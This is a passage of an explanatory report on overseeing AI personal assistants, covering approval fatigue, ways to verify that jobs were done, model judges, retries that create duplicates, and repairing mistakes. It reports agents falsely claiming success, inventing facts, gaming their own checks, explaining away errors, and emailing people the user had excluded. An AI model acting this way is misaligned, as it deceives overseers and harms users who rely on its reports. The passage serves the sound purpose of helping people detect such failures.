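Fo had most of its lead with the guardrails off, so that lead came from other parts of the harness, such as its instructions and the way it handles context. The guardrails added about 6 points of trust, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +13.9, so they may have made no difference overall. They changed completion by half a point, with an interval from −4.3 to +5.1. Chance could also explain Fo's lead over Opus 5.5 in completion, but not its lead in trust.

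In individual runs with the guardrails on, the assistant still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but the software held them and the assistant asked the user. In one task, the user said never to copy his wife, Noor, on emails to vendors, and a tile studio later copied her on its reply. All three base models had acknowledged the rule but copied her on their answers in every run. Fo without guardrails also copied her, even though it had saved the rule on her contact card. With guardrails, it left her off all three times.

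OpenClaw also left Noor off in every run, so a model can follow such a rule without Fo's guardrails. In another task, a building manager asked the assistant to email a moving company that the user had never mentioned. All three base models sent the email every time. OpenClaw and both versions of Fo asked first, so in that case the guardrails weren't needed.

The traps on unsupported claims are the most relevant to false reports. They tested whether an assistant would invent opening hours or an airport terminal, or describe a document that had never arrived. Wajo also counted a false report that an order had been placed. The base models made unsupported claims in 15% to 23% of these runs, OpenClaw in 17%, and Fo without guardrails in 2 of 33 runs. The full version of Fo made none in 32 runs, but with so few runs, its true rate could still be several percent.

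Fo's caution took more of the user's time. On the controls, where the user had no objection, the simulated user replied to Fo 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the base models. Most of the difference remained without the guardrails. Replies are only a rough measure of questions, because the user also replied to reports.

In most of the messages it changed, the privacy guardrail removed a detail the user had asked to share, such as his travel dates or a property's address. This didn't change any of the grades, but some recipients lacked information they needed. Another restriction stopped the assistant from using the user's task list once an outsider had joined an email thread, so it couldn't record a vendor's reply on the list.

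Wajo's staff read every violation the graders had flagged and found no cases where Fo had caused clear harm, compared with 15 to 34 for each base model and 15 for OpenClaw. An outside reader might have judged some of them differently. The simulated user also made wrong decisions 11% of the time, though Wajo excluded the runs where this changed a grade. OpenClaw's completion rate was lower partly because it was missing tools. The test didn't include Muse or Instinct, which outsiders can't run in a simulated world.

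The matched controls and the checks of final state make the test more informative than a company's usual comparison with its rivals. The test is good evidence that the harness affects how often an assistant oversteps, but weaker evidence that Fo would keep a 94% trust rate in a real inbox. Even in the simulated world, Fo left 29% of the errands unfinished or wrong, and the test included only the kinds of traps its makers had thought of. When no guardrail covered a situation, such as accepting a meeting on a thread the user had handed over, the full version committed the user as readily as the version without guardrails.

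### Do people read approval requests?

Approval protects the user only if she notices when something is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands that deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't show that users approve them without reading.

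In a test with dangerous commands, testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, which summarized Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on. This suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognize. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had a stake in the result.

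Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Many requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved a request that showed the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do. A card showing a text message and its recipient is much easier to judge, so people may catch more mistakes in email than in code, though none of these studies measured that.

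People also grant permanent permissions just to dismiss requests. In a small survey before the Conleash experiment, 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" for this reason, and only three said they read the requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work rather than growing trust. A maker that treats a long run of approvals as a reason to ask less often could therefore be mistaken. Users should review their permanent permissions occasionally, since one they gave to dismiss a card about Dana might cover messages to everyone.

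Asking less often makes sense where a mistake would cost little. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, r the chance that the user notices, and L the time a mistake would cost her. A request then saves, on average:

p × r × L

Suppose 2% of an assistant's emails contain a serious mistake, the user notices half of these mistakes when asked to approve the emails, and each one she misses would take her an hour to deal with. An approval request then saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 minutes, or 36 seconds, per email, so it is worthwhile if she can read it in 15 seconds. If the assistant turns on the wrong lamp 2% of the time and she can fix it in ten seconds, a request saves her only a tenth of a second. The lamp requests also do harm if they teach her to approve without looking. If she then notices only 10% of the email mistakes, each email request saves her only about 7 seconds.

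The content of a request also affects r. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticizes requests such as "Allow this action?" that give no context. With "Send this email to 14 people, including two outside your company", the user can see what she would be agreeing to.

Users can also reduce interruptions by approving a plan instead of every step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, according to Hyrax, compared with about 3% of single requests. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with and is easy to change before the work starts. For a trip, the assistant could list the train, the hotel, the total price and the two people it intends to email, and the user could approve the list once. The harness then has to hold any action that isn't on the list, such as booking a more expensive hotel or sending a third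 email, because the approved plan alone is only an instruction, which the assistant might not follow.

Conleash offers an option between "once" and "always" that lets the user grant permission within a boundary, such as one folder or one recipient. Participants chose such permissions 3.5 times as often with Conleash as with ordinary permission requests. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A user who allowed her assistant to email the builder while he was renovating her kitchen may not want it to answer him during a dispute over the bill.

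## Checking that a job was done and repairing it when it was not

Permissions and approvals limit the harm an assistant can do, but they don't show whether it did what the user asked. Somebody has to check the actual result to find out. For most jobs this takes less than a minute if the user knows what to look for.

### Deciding what counts as done

Before the assistant starts, the user first decides what must be true for the job to count as done. Four lines are enough to list these conditions for the request about the dentist, Dana and the jazz.

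| Part of the request | What counts as done | Record to ask for | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the appointment | The clinic has booking 4471 on Friday and nothing on Wednesday | The clinic's confirmation | The clinic's booking page, or a phone call |
| Update the calendar | One dentist event this week, at the time the clinic has | A link to the event | The week view in the calendar app |
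| Tell Dana | Dana Ruiz has a text with the same day and time | The text as sent | The message thread on the phone |
| Play jazz | Jazz is coming from the kitchen speaker | None | The kitchen |

The second line requires one dentist event because a looser test would miss a common mistake. If the assistant added a Friday event but left the old one on Wednesday, the answer to "Is there a dentist event on Friday?" would still be yes. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, apply the same principle to software that checks an agent's work. When their agent records an invoice, the check compares the invoice number and the amount, because an entry can exist but be incomplete.

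*Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that operate programs through the screen, adds two conditions for a check. It should show that the agent made the change. If jazz was already playing before the request, hearing it afterward doesn't show that the agent started it. The check should also show that whatever the user wanted to keep is unchanged. Here, looking at the rest of the week's calendar is enough to confirm this.

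Without a test from the user, an agent has to make up its own, which may be too easy. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes an agent that had to get a hardware design to reproduce a game console's picture exactly. Its repairs cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold but did not eliminate it. The agent then compared frame 40 of the design's output with frame 60 of its own software model, measured no difference, and took this as proof of a perfect match. Users can help by including a test in the request, such as "You're finished when the clinic's booking page shows Friday."

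### Reading the state

Next, the user asks for a record she can open, such as the sent message or a link to the event. She learns little from the record until she opens it, because a model can invent a confirmation number just as it can invent other facts. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed all three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

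She should then check the result without going through the assistant. Quin, an assistant that handles email, tasks and customer records, has a help page for when it reports something it didn't do. The page advises users to open the sent folder directly and to look in the drafts folder, where an email may land if it fails to send. A missing meeting may be on another of the user's calendars, or in an invitation she hasn't accepted yet. Changes can take up to three minutes to appear, so she may not see them if she looks immediately.

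The same page attributes most false confirmations to a connection that dropped without showing an error. A company has some interest in blaming the connection rather than the model, but the user checks the same places whichever is at fault.

If she has time for only one check, she should open the clinic's booking page, because the calendar, the text to Dana and the assistant's report may all repeat the same wrong time.

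### Checking hundreds of items

The first step in checking a bulk job is to count the emails, which is quicker than opening each one. Suppose the inbox held 1,240 emails and the assistant reports that it archived 300 newsletters. The inbox should now hold 940 emails plus any that have arrived since, and the archive should have grown by 300. If the inbox holds only 925, at least 15 more emails have left it, perhaps for the trash.

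Matching counts don't show that the assistant archived the right emails. For that, the user can open a random sample. If a share p of the archived emails is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all turn out to be right is about:

(1 − p)^n

If she opens 30 of the 300 emails and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of them are wrong, because if 10% were wrong, a sample of 30 would be clean only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). For a clean sample of n emails, the 95% limit is roughly 3/n, so opening 60 would lower it to 5%, and opening 100 would lower it to 3%. The exact limit for 30 out of 300 is 27 emails, or 9%, because she has already seen a tenth of them.

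That is still a lot of misplaced mail. A sample of 30 with no errors is reassuring for newsletters, where a few mistakes do little harm, but much less reassuring for invoices.

If one of the 30 is wrong, the limit rises to about 15%, but it is more useful to know what kind of mistake it was. If the assistant mistook a shop's receipt for a newsletter, searching for that shop will probably find the other mistakes like it.

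The calculation holds only if the sample is random. The 30 newest emails are a poor sample because they may come from just a few senders, and the mistakes may be in older emails. Opening every tenth email is usually close enough to random. A sample of the archive also won't include newsletters that the assistant missed, because those are still in the inbox.

A random sample will probably miss a single important mistake, such as an archived letter from the tax office. Searching the archive for the tax office, the bank and the landlord takes less time and is far more likely to find it.

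### When a look is worth the time

Checking everything would cancel out much of the benefit of having an assistant. A check is worthwhile when:

chance that "done" is false × loss if nobody notices > cost of looking

Suppose the assistant reports that it has paid a credit-card bill, and missing the payment would bring a £40 penalty. In Advani's airline tests, about 11% of the reports of success were false. At that rate, not checking the report costs the user an average of 0.11 × £40, or £4.40. If it takes her a minute to check her bank account and she values her time at £15 an hour, checking costs her 25p.

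The 11% comes from simulated customer-service conversations, and the rate for a simple bill payment could be much lower. But the check would be worthwhile even at a rate of 1%, because the average loss would be 40p, which is still more than 25p. It stops being worthwhile only when the rate falls below about 0.6%.

She should check the account a couple of days before the deadline, when she can still pay, rather than at the end of the month. Checking several payments at once also takes less effort than checking each one separately.

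Checking that a job was done isn't worth the time when a mistake, such as leaving a newsletter in the inbox, takes only seconds to fix. The same is true of approving lamp commands.

### Can another model do the checking?

Companies that run agents can't inspect every job by hand, so many have a second language model read the record and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 of the customer-service conversations.

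The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

None of the judges scored above 0.65. Advani tried showing them the whole conversation, removing the agent's last message, adding a five-point checklist, deleting everything the agent had written, and asking for a turn-by-turn review. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's last message was removed. In another test, the judges also got the full task specification, which the agent had never seen, and Sonnet scored 0.63.

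Confident wording misled the judges. Whether or not the job had been done, three of them rated conversations with wording such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 closer to completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with wording such as "I cannot". All five were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success.

Wording can't be the whole explanation. In AppWorld, the test with simulated personal apps, the judges saw only a list of tool calls, with no prose, and the best score was 0.54. Advani found that the judges took a long, complicated list of calls as a sign that the agent had finished.

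A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words, gives extra weight to those that appear in few conversations, and learns from labeled examples which ones tend to accompany a false success. It scored about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training examples. Staff who reviewed the 10% of conversations that the program ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if they used the best judge.

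But half of the conversations in that 10% would be false alarms. The program also depends on the vocabulary of one business. When it was trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the other way round, it scored at most about 0.69, and it needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new business to get back to around 0.8. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, a fifth to a quarter of both the program's and the judges' verdicts flipped. A personal assistant does many kinds of job, and its maker may have few labeled examples of each, so I don't expect a word counter to work as well there.

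For AppWorld, Advani trained a similar program on the tool calls instead of the words, and it distinguished false successes from honest failures with a score of 0.95. The clearest sign of a false success was that the agent looked up many things but changed nothing before declaring itself finished. A user who can see her assistant's activity log can check for this too. If she asked it to move an event and the log contains only searches, it didn't move the event.

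These methods all rely on a record of the job. A stronger judge than the ones Advani used may assess that record more accurately, but it still can't detect that the kitchen is silent if the speaker returned "Playing". A direct check of the state can detect this, and Advani suggests using one where the stakes are high.

Fixed rules are another way to check an agent's work. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) wrote short programs that compare an agent's answer with the tool results behind it. One program, which recalculates any total the agent gives, caught 60% of failed runs on its own. Adding a second, which checks that the agent made every required tool call, raised the share to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 good runs. On 120 later runs, the two caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

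These results are excellent, but the agents ran mostly on small models, and someone had to know in advance which tool calls each task required, which is easy for "pay these four bills" but hard for "sort out my trip". A wrong number also passes the rules if it came from the tool.

### Assistants that check their own work

An assistant could check the result before it reports that a job is done, but agents often skip this step. *RUIBench* (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, control robots. Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82% of its failed runs, and Codex at the end of 71%. In a closer analysis of 23 tasks, Claude Code made 70% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92%.

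The agents often already had evidence that their claims were false. A fresh model that saw only the last images the agent had received recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Telling the agents when an action had failed helped little, lowering the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success from 87.5% to 81.2%.

A separate checker seems more promising than asking the agent to be careful. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce in which an agent can't finish until a checker has inspected the result. The checker gets the user's request and can read the files and apps, but it can't edit them and doesn't get the agent's plan or claims. In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the downloads folder contained all 14, which could easily have been mistaken for success, but the checker opened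 the calendar's own data and found eight.

The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and attempted 108 long computer tasks. The checker rejected nine final results, eight of them correctly, but passed 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it. Most of the flawed results it passed had a wrong value or rested on a mistake in reasoning. The checker worked from the same sources as the agent and tended to interpret them the same way, so it reached the same wrong answer. The checker still helped, since switching it off lowered the share of fully correct tasks from 26.9% to 23.1%.

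This kind of self-check therefore detects a missing event more reliably than an event on the wrong day. When an assistant reports that it has verified its work, the user can focus her own brief check on the dates, amounts and names.

She can also imitate the separate checker by opening a new conversation and asking, "Which dentist appointments are in my calendar this week?" This encourages the assistant to search the calendar, while "Did you move my appointment?" encourages it to repeat its earlier answer. None of these studies tested this on a personal assistant, and opening the calendar herself is still better.

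### How well people catch errors

People also check poorly when a result looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six small programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

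In the first round, they fixed 28% of these hidden defects. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the second. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed the defect, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Better programmers caught more, but people with more experience of using agents did not.

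Participants' alertness also faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed at the previous task, but 1 of 11 when it had since completed one task flawlessly. These samples are small, but one bad experience with an assistant may not keep a user watchful for long.

A method that looks sensible can also mislead people. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge answers that the team's browser agent had already produced. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

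The researchers then built the list into a better interface and tested it on 12 new people. The participants judged 77% of answers correctly, against 73% with the ordinary log, a difference that chance could easily explain. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident than before, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The interface put green check marks next to requirements the agent had assessed as met, and the researchers suspect these contributed to the higher confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites other studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

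Personal jobs are often easier to check than code. A user can quickly look in the thread to see whether the text to Dana was sent. I expect people to do much better at checking single messages and appointments than these studies suggest. A long research summary or a review of six months of bills is closer to what the participants faced. For those, it makes more sense to test a few results against the written requirements than to read the assistant's description of its method.

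### Look again before trying again

When an assistant reports that it has paid a bill but the payment doesn't appear in the account, people naturally tell it to pay again, and they can end up paying twice.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three situations that look the same when a request has timed out and a search finds nothing:

| What happened to the first attempt | What a second attempt does |
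|---|---|
| It failed for good | Completes the job |
| It is still on its way and will go through later | Creates a duplicate |
| It worked, but the record hasn't appeared yet | Creates a duplicate |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured what agents do when they can't tell whether an action worked, using 25,930 runs on simulated services for email, payments, social media posts and other work. When an action had worked but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had worked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, checking didn't help, and they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 68%. Across the experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

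Waiting before checking prevents duplicates only if the wait is longer than the delay. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out a duplicate unless there is a known limit on how late the first request can arrive. If the request failed, the agent has to try again at some point, but until then it can't tell a failed request from a slow one. Whatever moment it picks, a slower request could still arrive afterwards. In runs where the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of them.

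Services can avoid acting twice on a repeated request by using an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the request. If the same label arrives again, the service returns the first result without repeating the action. When Li gave every service such keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that had omitted or changed the key. The way a key is described can also lead an agent to choose the wrong one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when Liu and colleagues described a second, invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key".

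A user can't add a key to an ordinary email or bank transfer, so she has to find out what happened to the first attempt. For an email, she can look in the sent folder, the outbox and the drafts, then look again a few minutes later. For a payment, she should check both pending and completed transactions. If the payment isn't in either list, she should ask the bank or the company she was paying. The software that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe does something similar. Its check can return yes, no or "unknown", and on "unknown" the software waits and checks again instead of retrying.

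Asking someone who knows whether an action was completed can be safer than looking it up. In Li's tests, strong models duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up but that had no protection against repeats, and only 13% of actions they could not look up. When they could not look an action up, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

There are exceptions. If the bill is due today and the bank can't give an answer, the user may prefer to risk paying twice, since she can probably get the second payment back but not the £40. Sending an angry email to a landlord twice may be worse than sending it late.

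Once it is safe to try again, telling the agent what is still wrong, such as "Booking 4471 still shows Wednesday," is better than just telling it to try again. Dubey restarted 55 failed runs from the last step where the agent had gathered information. Restarting alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check it had failed, without giving it the right answer, fixed 45%. Supplying the correct values as well did no better, at 36%.

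Retrying won't help if the tool itself is broken, because the tool will return the same bad result. Quin's help page suggests disconnecting and reconnecting the service, then creating a test item by hand to check the connection.

### Undoing the damage

Suppose the clinic still has the appointment on Wednesday, but the calendar and a text sent to Dana both say Friday. The user should start with the clinic. If the user can still book the Friday slot, the calendar and the text need no changes. If not, she moves the calendar event back to Wednesday and sends Dana a correction.

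An assistant can do some of this, but undoing a mistake is a new action that needs its own check. One of Li's tasks was to refund a duplicate charge but not the original, and an agent could refund the wrong one. An instruction that identifies the exact item, such as "Delete the dentist event on Wednesday at 2:00 pm," is safer than "Delete the duplicate." A refund also doesn't fully undo a double payment, because the account may be overdrawn until the money comes back.

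An assistant's explanation of what went wrong is newly generated text, and it can be as false as the original report. *Finding the Right Fit* describes three cases in which an agent noticed a mismatch in its own work, explained it away as a fault in its own test, a problem it had already fixed, or something that was wrong before it started, and then stopped. An explanation is still useful as a hint about where to look. If the assistant blames a lost connection to the calendar, the user can check in the settings whether the calendar is connected.
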